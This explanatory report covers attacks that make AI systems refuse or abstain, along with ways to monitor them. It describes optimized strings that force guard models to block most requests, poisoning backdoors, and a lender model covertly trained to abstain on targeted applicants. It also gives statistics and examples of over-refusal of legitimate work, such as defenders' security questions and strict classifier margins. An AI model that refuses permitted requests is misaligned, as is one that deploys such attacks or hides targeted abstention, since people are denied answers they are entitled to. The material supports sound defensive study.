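# Attacks that make AI systems refuse to answer, and how monitoring can detect them

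## Abstention and the ways an attacker can cause it

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer that someone asked for. Abstentions include a chatbot's refusal on safety grounds, an "I don't know", a filter's block and a hand-over to a human clerk. Designers allow for abstention because a wrong or dangerous answer often does more harm than no answer. But an outsider may find a way to make the system abstain, perhaps on a subject they choose. An *induced abstention* is one that someone deliberately caused on a request the system would otherwise have answered.

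Attacks that cause abstention predate today's chatbots. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied neural networks paired with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that small changes to an input could not have altered the network's output. If the proof fails, the system abstains and passes the case to a fallback, which may be a person. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data cut the share of inputs the certifier could certify by up to 95 percentage points when a hidden trigger was present. The network's predictions could still be correct, but its operators could not use them and had to rely on the fallback.

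### Why systems abstain

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys abstention in large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. According to the survey, a model may abstain because the query is ambiguous or unanswerable, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or because an answer might conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

Developers use safety training to teach a model to decline requests for harmful help. A chatbot asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock may apologize instead of giving one. This is a *refusal*, an abstention in which the model or its filter signals that it will not answer, usually on safety grounds. A refusal of a harmless request is a *false refusal*, whether or not anyone intended it.

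A *guard model* is a separate classifier that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes classifiers that can stop a reply while the model is still producing it, and that attach a policy category such as "cyber". An office administrator who asks how to test their company's network for weak passwords might see the answer stop partway through.

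A model can also abstain without an attack, because it lacks the knowledge to answer. When a user asks who wrote a novel that does not exist, a reliable model replies, "I don't know of that book." *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how LLMs handle unanswerable questions, also counts "I am not sure" and an objection to the question itself as abstentions, but not a direct answer without caveats.

Classifiers that output probabilities can abstain by a fixed rule. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, define a model's uncertainty on an input *x* as

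g(x) = 1 − (the highest probability the model gives to any label).

The model answers if g(x) is below a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. With τ = 0.3, a model that gives its best label a probability of 0.9 answers, and one that gives it 0.6 abstains. The rule is only as reliable as the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct. Mail-sorting machines also pass on what they cannot read. The US Postal Service reports that its machines can read about 99 percent of addresses, compared with fewer than half in the 1990s (USPS, 2024). Images of the doubtful addresses, about 2.3 million a day, go to clerks at a centre in Salt Lake City.

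Wen and colleagues combine the causes of abstention in one function. It uses three scores between 0 and 1 for how answerable the query is, how confident the model is, and how well the query and answer fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers without reservation only if all three are 1. An attacker therefore needs to lower only one score to cause abstention.

The causes may not be fully separate inside a model either. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differ in a phrase or two: ambiguous or clear, about a fictional or a real thing, harmful or harmless. For each cause, they averaged the model's internal activations on each side of the pairs and took the difference, which gives a direction in activation space. Adding any of the three directions in the middle layers made the model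 abstain on questions it should answer. The directions overlapped weakly, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Even so, when the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model stopped abstaining on a question about a made-up film character and invented an actress who had played her. They tested only two small models, and the method requires access to the weights, so an attacker could not use it directly against a hosted service. The results still give operators a reason to count "I don't know" answers alongside safety refusals, because an attack that changes one kind of abstention may also change another.

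### What makes it an attack

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, give a formal definition for safety filters. Let f be the filter, with output 1 when it flags a request as unsafe and 0 when it lets the request through. Each request consists of the user's own words, m_u, joined (⊕) to a prompt template, m_t, the standing text that an application wraps around whatever the user types. The attacker changes the template to g(m_t), or corrupts the filter so that f becomes f′, or does both. For a harmless m_u the attack succeeds when

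f(m_u ⊕ m_t) = 0 and f′(m_u ⊕ g(m_t)) = 1.

A definition of the same form covers every kind of abstention. Let E be everything that shapes the system's behaviour except the request itself, from its training data to the documents it reads, and let E′ be E after the attacker's change. An abstention is induced when the system answers a harmless request under E but declines it under E′.

The clean condition is easy to skip, but without it nobody can tell an induced abstention from a false refusal that would have happened anyway. One run with the attack and one without may not be enough, because LLM output is usually partly random. If a model declines a question one time in ten without any attack, some attacks will appear to succeed by chance. Researchers therefore report an *attack success rate*, the share of targeted requests on which the attack produces the outcome the attacker wants.

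Jailbreak attackers look for false negatives, harmful requests that the filter passes as safe, while attackers who induce abstention look for false positives, safe requests that the filter blocks. Defences against jailbreaks can make it easier to induce abstention. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examined agents, LLMs that carry out tasks with software tools, in a simulated environment. False warnings in untrusted content led the agents to withhold legitimate actions, and instructions to put caution first could make this worse.

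Induced abstention also differs from attacks that exhaust computing time, although both deny service. *From Shield to Target* (2026) treats the latter as a search for the input that maximises a measure such as output length, hidden reasoning, tool calls or delay. In its tests, delays grew up to 148-fold, and one poisoned document could saturate a guard model that several agents shared. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) traces these attacks back to "sponge examples", inputs that inflated computation in neural networks before LLMs. Such attacks produce long outputs and large bills, whereas a refusal is short and cheap. On Anthropic's interface, a classifier's refusal even arrives as a successful response, so an operator who watches only error rates will miss it.

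### Whose answers change

A person whose odd query makes a chatbot refuse usually blocks only their own answer, because the next user's request starts fresh. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an availability breakdown as interference with "the ability of other users or processes" to get timely access to a system, so this kind of refusal does not qualify. To deny answers to other people, an attacker needs to affect something that their requests also pass through.

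| Shared channel | Access the attacker needs | Who loses answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Write access to a configuration file, or a bad template that people adopt | Everyone whose requests use the template |
| Document collection | Permission to add or edit a document | Everyone whose question brings up that document |
| Web page or file | Control of content that the system will open | Anyone who has the system read it |
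| Conversation history | A way to get text into a running conversation | Whoever continues that conversation |
| Training data or the model itself | A way to add examples, fine-tune the model or supply it | All users, or those whose requests match a trigger or target |
| Sensor | A way to alter a signal, sound or scene that the system takes in | Whoever relies on the machine |

Some of these kinds of access are much harder to get than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might change a template by exploiting a software flaw on the user's computer or posing as a trustworthy supplier of templates. Planting a document can be much easier. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system answers a question using documents fetched from a collection and placed in the model's input, and some collections accept text from almost anyone. As NIST explains, LLM applications do not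 keep instructions and data in separate channels, so a sentence in a fetched page can work like a command from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Conversation history is a less obvious channel. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a classifier's refusal, or to clear the history, because later requests will otherwise be refused too. A passage that enters a long-running conversation once, such as in a pasted email, can therefore block later harmless questions.

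Attackers can also target robots through their sensors. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) injected safety phrases through the audio input of a robot's language model. They trace the weakness to designs that pass unauthenticated speech straight to the model.

A private query can also become a shared channel later. Lorenz and colleagues point out that training data often come from end users or the open web. If an operator trains on customers' conversations, those customers' queries can influence later models.

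### What the attacker wants blocked

An attacker's bluntest aim is to make the system block everything. This might be done with a short string that makes a guard model flag every request, or by feeding a monitoring system sensor readings that it treats as unreliable. *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of AI agents for industrial maintenance, classes this as an availability failure because the agent takes no wrong action, and observes that such an attack is easy for the operator to notice.

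Blocking a chosen topic is less noticeable. In a RAG system, an attacker can do this by planting a *blocking document*, which is meant to stop the system from answering a particular question. NIST describes a related attack in which the attacker injects text forbidding a chatbot to use its search function, while the rest of the service keeps working.

The attacker may even own the model. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to be unsure about them, and the abstention rule then sends them into a tedious review. The researchers built such a model on a public credit dataset, targeting applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. Training was normal for everyone else, but for the target group it pushed the probability of the correct label towards 0.6 and that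 of the wrong one towards 0.4. Because the correct label was still the more likely one, accuracy barely changed, going from 91.7 to 91.8 percent overall and from 93.6 to 93.7 percent within the group. An auditor who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the manipulation, but the mismatch between 60 percent confidence and 94 percent accuracy would reveal it if the test data included enough people from the group.

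Other attackers want an automated check to fail. Suppose a company uses an LLM to screen incoming files for malware, and one file contains text that makes the LLM refuse to answer. The screening program then has no verdict, and it either holds the file or lets it through, depending on what its builders decided, perhaps without much thought, about missing verdicts. The attacker needs no shared channel, because they only need to block the answer about their own file.

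### The abstention profile

A total count of abstentions will reveal an attack that blocks everything, but it can hide one that blocks a single topic. An *abstention profile* is a table of how often a system abstains on each topic during a given period. These invented figures describe a general-purpose assistant over two weeks:

| Topic | Requests per week | Abstentions, week 1 | Abstentions, week 2 |
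|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 7,000 | 70 (1%) | 70 (1%) |
| Tax | 2,800 | 84 (3%) | 84 (3%) |
| Vaccines | 200 | 10 (5%) | 90 (45%) |
| All topics | 10,000 | 164 (1.6%) | 244 (2.4%) |

The overall rate changes by less than one percentage point, while the assistant goes from declining one vaccine question in twenty to declining nearly half. The jump alone does not prove an attack, because a new model version or a week of stranger questions could also cause it. Telling these causes apart takes a controlled comparison and a measure of *divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution is from another.

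Filling in the table takes some care because Anthropic's interface handles refusals in three ways. A classifier's block carries a machine-readable label, a failed input check returns an error code, and the model's own refusal comes back as ordinary text. An operator who counts only the labels will miss all of the model's own refusals. To find those, a person or program must read the answers. *AbstentionBench* uses a second LLM to do this.

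## Harmless questions that models refuse

Models refuse some harmless questions even when nobody is attacking them, and an attacker can copy the wording that produces these refusals. The share of harmless questions that a model refuses without an attack is its base rate of false refusals. An operator who does not know this rate cannot tell when something has raised it.

### Defenders whose questions sound like attacks

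People who defend computer networks have to ask about malware and break-ins, often in the same words attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the students' requests, or 12.2 percent. The researchers count all of these as false refusals because the competition was sanctioned.

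| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| With / without attack vocabulary | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With / without a statement of authorization | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| Attack vocabulary with / without authorization | 50.0% / 28.7% |
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8% |
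| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary was a list of eleven words, including "exploit". The researchers describe the prompts with and without these words as semantically equivalent, but the students wrote the prompts for different purposes, so part of the gap could come from what they were asking for. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained a listed word and that those prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most of the false refusals happened without any of the listed words.

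Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a refused prompt above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a whole request resembles a harmful one. An operator cannot explain false refusals with a list of banned words, and an attacker can cause them without such a list.

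Prompts that stated the user's authorization were refused more often. A second test gives better evidence that the authorization causes refusals. When the researchers had the prompts rewritten to remove the authorization but keep the technical request, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. In the example the paper prints, however, the rewrite also changed the stated purpose from training a team to improving one's own skills, so the drop may not be due to the authorization alone. The 50 percent figure for prompts with both features is even weaker evidence, because the other percentages imply that it is based on about ten prompts. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks, but they did not test this.

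All these rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, and in a sample of 200 replies their program flagged 50 percent as refusals, while human readers flagged 35 percent. Developers have also since replaced all three models. The differences between tasks are still large enough to matter, because ordinary events can raise the total refusal rate by changing the mix of questions. Suppose that 10 percent of a security team's questions concern system hardening and the rest concern log analysis. At the rates in the table, a model would refuse about 4 percent of all the team's questions. If an intrusion pushed the share of hardening questions to 40 percent, the total would rise to about 18 percent, even though the model refused each kind of question at the same rate as before.

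### An extra option that invites abstention

Wording can also make models abstain for reasons unrelated to safety. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was "True" or "False" given some premises. Every question had a definite answer, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the questions on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. In the paper's 2026 revision, which covers three commercial models, the share of "Unknown" answers ranged from 15 percent for a Gemini model on one dataset to 69 percent for GPT-5.4-nano on the other.

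The option had nearly the same effect when Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with words unrelated to the questions. Abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using the odd word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions with four answers, where no model chose an added "Unknown" more than 7.4 percent of the time.

To see whether the models could have answered, the researchers removed the "Unknown" option from the questions the models had abstained on. The models got about 66 percent right. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a model that could solve a third of these questions and guessed on the rest would do about as well. Some of the abstentions therefore probably reflected real doubt. A check of the models' written reasoning gave a similar result. In 40.6 percent of the cases, the reasoning had reached the correct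 answer, but the model still chose "Unknown".

The models also tended to abstain on the same questions each time. When Ling and colleagues repeated the questions three times, the models abstained every time on 66 percent of the affected ones, compared with the 8 percent expected if each attempt were independent. An operator who estimates a base rate by sending one question a hundred times may therefore get a rate that applies mostly to that question.

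The effect was stronger on harder questions and came mainly from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It largely faded in the bigger models of Google's Gemma family, so the most capable systems may be less affected. An application's prompt template could add such an option for every user at once. However, the experiments cover only questions with a fixed set of answers.

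### Scoring words by their effect on refusal

Someone who has a model's weights can predict which words will push it towards refusing. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) does this for eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They began with 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Each pair consisted of a word associated with harm and a neutral word of matching length. The researchers appended every word to every prompt and recorded the model's internal activations just before it began its reply. For prompt *p* and word pair *w*, they subtracted the activations with the neutral word from those with the harm word:

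D_pw = h_pw(harm) − h_pw(neutral)

The subtraction cancels whatever the prompt alone contributes, along with the effect of tacking any word on at the end. They then split each difference into four parts:

D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

Here μ is the average difference over all prompts and words, A_p is the part specific to the prompt, B_w is the part specific to the word pair, and I_pw is what remains. μ serves as the refusal direction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model the researchers studied most closely, μ accounted for 30 percent of the differences' squared size and B_w for 15 percent. Most harm words moved the activations in similar directions.

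A direction found this way might accompany refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested its effect by shifting the activations along it. Adding 1.5 times μ to the activations raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount after inserting a harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of equal size changed refusal by at most 2 points.

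The researchers scored each of 71,583 words by appending it to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and averaging how far the activations moved along the direction μ. The highest scores went mostly to sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime. A second ranking used harmless prompts that the model almost always answered. When the researchers appended the top ten words from that ranking to 20 new prompts of the same kind, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In nearly every refusal, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

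Each model needs its own ranking, because the other seven models' rankings only partly matched Qwen3.5-4B's, with rank correlations from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical order. Still, 60 words were in the top 1 percent for all eight models. An attacker without access to a model's weights could start with those words, though the researchers did not test any closed model. They also tried words they expected to reassure Qwen3.5-4B, including words about authorization, defence and education. None of these groups lowered refusal, which fits what happened to the students who explained they were on the defending team.

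### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Base rates can also change suddenly when a developer adjusts its filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately strict guard models. They flagged requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. This fallback is milder than a refusal, but the user still does not get an answer from Fable.

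Anthropic's launch post said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Its product manager Dianne Penn said the same in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Customers began complaining within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, described customers whose harmless questions the model refused to answer, with a greeting as the headline example. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic was working to make such errors rarer but would keep its strict overall approach.

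The low average is consistent with the customers' anger because fallbacks were spread unevenly among users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biology student got a fallback on nearly every question, while people who never asked about biology could go weeks without one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also affected independent testing, lowering Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

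At first, Anthropic did not tell users when requests about advanced AI development fell back to a weaker model. Researchers found the practice in the model's 319-page safety document. Two days after the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had apologized and would make these switches visible, and that it would give a reason to developers who use its programming interface. An operator could not have counted the hidden fallbacks, because they looked like ordinary answers.

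The next change made some false refusals more common. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that this meant more flags on harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Although nobody in this episode was trying to cause refusals, anyone who publicizes a jailbreak could provoke a similar tightening, and the extra refusals would affect everyone who uses the model.

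Many of these false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a separate account of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists debugging, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, and says that blocks on them are likely to be false positives. It also blocks a large fraction of requests in a "low-risk dual use" category, such as requests to find vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

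On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for which content to block, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

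Anthropic does not give a false-positive rate for the successor, Fable 5.1. It says the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates Fable 5.1's general release to 1 September. A company that built its product on Anthropic's models could therefore have seen false refusals rise for coding and fall steeply for biology within three months, without changing anything itself. Any comparison of abstention by topic over time has to allow for such changes.

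### How far a user can steer a refusal

A user who wants an answer can often get one by changing a single word. In tests on harmless prompts, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took the word with the highest refusal score and swapped in a synonym without harmful associations. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with a score near zero changed refusals by only 1 to 5 points. A random harmless synonym achieved most of the reduction, so the scores were more useful for finding the word to replace than for choosing its replacement. According to Anthropic's help page, if Fable users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a message is flagged, and they can reword the message and try again.

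Making a model refuse a harmless question is at least as easy as making it answer a harmful one. The experiments show that adding one word or one answer option to a harmless question can be enough. This doesn't work reliably, since models still answered many prompts containing even the highest-scoring words, and the best measurements come from small open models. The effect is also limited to the user's own session unless the wording reaches other people's requests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the safeguards on Opus 5 check files, memory, search results and connected tools as well as the user's message, so the words that trigger them can come from someone else.

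## Short strings that make a safety filter block everything

Text found by automated search can cause refusals far more reliably than a single alarming word. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang and colleagues searched for short strings that make a guard model block almost any request they are attached to. Their main target was Llama Guard, Meta's family of models that label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and identify the kind of harm.

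The attacker puts the string in the prompt template. To show how this could happen, Zhang and colleagues examined AnythingLLM, a framework for building LLM applications that lets users edit templates on a settings page or in local files. A public database of software flaws listed 46 in AnythingLLM, most involving unauthorized file access. In an example application that solved maths problems and used Llama Guard 3 as its safety filter, a string in the template made almost all requests fail.

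### How the search works

The search begins with a collection of openly harmful prompts. The program attaches each prompt to a set of safe requests and picks the prompt that triggers the filter most effectively. These early blocks are correct, because the combined text contains a harmful request. Over the following rounds, the program changes the harmful part until it is short and hard to understand, while the filter keeps blocking.

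In each round the program makes 32 variants of the current string, 24 by replacing tokens (words or pieces of words) and 8 by deleting them. It chooses replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate the swaps that would most raise the probability of the verdict "unsafe". This technique, called GCG, comes from research on jailbreaks. The program chooses deletions using attention values, which roughly measure how much each token contributes to the verdict. It then keeps the variant with the lowest loss among those that make the filter block more than 60 percent of the test requests.

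For a string *a*, the loss has three parts:

L(a) = average of CE(f(m ⊕ a), r) + 0.0001 × length(a)² + 0.1 × similarity(a, a₀)

The average is over safe requests *m*. CE is the cross-entropy between the filter's output and the target verdict *r*, "unsafe", and it approaches zero as the filter's probability for that verdict approaches one. The second part penalizes length in characters. The third penalizes similarity in meaning to *a₀*, the harmful prompt that the search started from, which a separate language model scores.

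A string of 40 characters adds 0.16 to the loss and one of 180 characters adds 3.24, so the search rarely keeps long strings. The strings for Llama Guard 3 averaged 179 characters with GCG alone and 40 with the full method. The similarity penalty is at most about 0.1, which is as much as the search gains by trimming a 50-character string to 39. The method is therefore better at making strings short than at making them look innocent, and many of the results still contain recognizable harmful words among the nonsense. Someone who read the template file would have a fair chance of noticing the string.

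### Results by model and position

Zhang and colleagues tested the strings on everyday questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. None of the test requests had been used to find the strings. They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of safe requests blocked or refused.

| Target | String at the end | At the start | At a random position |
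|---|---|---|---|
| *With access to the weights* | | | |
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (a chatbot) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| *Without access* | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

Random placement is the hardest case for the attacker, but an attacker who edits a template usually knows where the user's words will go and can choose the position. A list of banned words also offers little protection. When the researchers barred special characters and every word on a list of toxic terms, the search still found strings, averaging 49 characters, that made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6 percent of requests. Under the same restriction, the rate for the first Llama Guard was lower, at 81.3 percent.

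Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard has become more vulnerable with each version because its developers pay too little attention to false positives. The vulnerability did grow, but mostly for strings placed at the start of a request or at random positions. When the string is at the end, all three versions fail almost completely. The explanation is also too simple, because Llama Guard 3 makes few false positives when nobody is attacking it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran it on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. It blocked only 5.2 percent of them. A low rate of accidental false positives evidently does little to show how a filter will hold up against someone trying to cause them.

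The strings worked best on short requests. Everyday questions usually had fewer than 300 characters and were the easiest to block, while logic and programming tasks often had more than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to length, although length and task varied together in their data. An experiment by Lek and colleagues supports this explanation. When they moved a harmful cue to different positions in prompts padded with filler, several guard models became much less accurate if the cue came early in a long prompt. Guard models of this kind process text from left to right and classify it at the end, which may also explain why strings at the end of a request work so well.

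The strings themselves don't let the attacker choose which topic to block, because the loss rewards blocking and does not reward letting other requests through. Strings optimized for a single kind of task blocked 98.9 percent of requests on Llama Guard 3, nearly the same as strings optimized for all kinds. The attacker can target a topic only by choosing where to put the string. A string in a tax assistant's template blocks tax questions because the assistant receives little else. In a general chatbot's template, it would raise every row of the abstention profile at once, though topics that attract long questions might rise less.

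### Attacks without the weights

Companies rarely publish the weights of their commercial models, so an attacker often has only the model's replies to work from. In this version of the search, the program replaces, deletes and reorders words at random, and the first part of the loss becomes the share of test requests that the filter blocks. A round can take 600 queries because the program tests each of 30 variants on 20 requests.

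The 85.1 percent on Llama Guard 3 probably overstates what a complete outsider could do. The program took its replacement words from a list of those that had appeared often in the earlier searches, which did use the models' weights. An attacker could still build such a list from any open guard model, but it would work better against related models than against an unrelated system.

The best strings caused refusals for only 15.5 percent of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 52.7 percent on GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues report rates similar to GPT-4o's for Google's Gemini, without figures. They suggest that reasoning models resist the attack because nonsense text has less effect on a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that such a model writes before answering. But this can't explain the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, because neither is a reasoning model in the usual sense. OpenAI's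 *Reasoning best practices* distinguishes reasoning models, such as o3, from its GPT models, such as GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o belongs with the latter. GPT-4o also held up better than GPT-3.5 when the researchers poisoned the models' fine-tuning data. They again credit this to reasoning, without testing the idea.

The design of the search may partly explain GPT-4o's low figure. The share of requests blocked can change the loss by at most 1, while cutting a string from 70 characters to 16 lowers the length penalty by 0.46. The program would therefore accept that cut even if it lowered the success rate by more than 40 percentage points. It also keeps any variant that blocks more than 10 percent of the test requests, whereas the threshold in the other version is 60 percent. GPT-4o's rates, 12.0 to 15.5 percent, are just above the 10 percent threshold. A search that allowed longer strings might have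 done better. GPT-4o was still harder to attack than GPT-3.5, which refused far more often under the same search.

An attacker can also build a string on an open model and try it on a closed one. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8 percent of requests, Vicuna 54.8 percent, the first Llama Guard 27.8 percent and GPT-4o 0.7 percent, which is close to no effect. Zhang and colleagues say that strings transfer best between models with similar architectures or training data. The results for Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4o fit that explanation, but the strings worked about twice as often on Vicuna, a chatbot, as on the first Llama Guard, which is from the same family as Llama Guard 3. Vicuna was the easiest model to attack throughout, so its result may reflect general weakness more than similarity to Llama Guard 3.

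### Two defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the input, since changing a few characters may stop an optimized string from working. The other adds an optimized defensive text to counteract the attacker's string. With either defence, the filters still blocked at least 40 percent of attacked requests. They also became much less accurate when there was no attack, catching fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and blocking more than 10 percent of safe ones.

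*From Shield to Target* mentions a third method, a perplexity filter, but reports no test of it. Such a filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and strings of jumbled words score high. The paper describes optimized strings as easy to expose this way. Detection would be enough against a jailbreak, because the operator can reject the suspicious request, but in this attack a rejection is what the attacker wants. The operator has to find the string, remove it and then answer the question, or at least tell the user that something is wrong with their template.

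Zhang and colleagues recommend that users protect their software against intrusion and phishing, and that someone inspect the text the application actually sends if many requests start to fail. An operator who keeps the templates on its own server could also run the guard model twice, once on the full request and once on the user's words alone. If the two verdicts repeatedly disagree on harmless questions, the template is at fault.

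### Newer guard models

The models in these experiments are now old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model release notes*. Researchers have since measured false positives in newer guard models, mostly with naturally worded text. The table shows results from Lek and colleagues. F1, scored out of 100, is high only if a model catches most harmful text and most of what it flags is harmful.

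| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts blocked | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |

The models that block the fewest harmless prompts also tend to let more harmful ones through. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the Llama Guard models blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed 78 to 96 percent of harmful ones. The rate of false positives also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. Figures in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) imply that WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts but 78 of 100 chosen to be difficult. By the same figures,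 Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 of the ordinary prompts and 10 of the difficult ones.

Lek and colleagues think that guard models overreact because developers train them to predict a single word, the verdict, and a few telltale phrases are often enough to get it right. When they revealed prompts to the models a tenth at a time, the estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to near certain at one fragment. A filter that behaves like this is an obvious target for a short string. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, asks how well each label would explain the whole text *x*:

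s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

LLaDA-Guard blocks when its score s is above zero. Every token contributes to the score, so a few bad tokens should have more to outweigh, and the model's estimates did rise more gradually. Both points suggest some resistance to short strings, but Lek and colleagues did not search for such strings against LLaDA-Guard or any of the others. Their figures therefore don't show how well Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard would withstand an attacker who has the weights.

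Detectors for prompt injection, which look for planted instructions instead of harmful topics, have a similar weakness. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that words typical of attacks raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure compares two different sets of prompts. In a fairer test, the researchers removed such words from 113 harmless prompts. False positives fell from 53.9 to 23.8 percent for ProtectAI's detector, from 58.5 to 47.7 percent for Lakera's and from 11.5 to 1.7 percent for Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Two other detectors blocked more than three quarters of the prompts with or without the words. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that no earlier work had reported a fix that eliminates such errors on harmless security-related prompts from public sources.

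Automated searches can find fluent questions that trigger refusals, as well as nonsense strings. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most successful, to write 582 harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. Across nine models, refusal rates on these questions were 85 percent higher, in relative terms, than on the best earlier test set. Each refusal affects only the person who asked the question, but the results suggest that a chatbot that resists jumbled text may still be vulnerable to fluent attacks.

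### Pictures that trigger the filter

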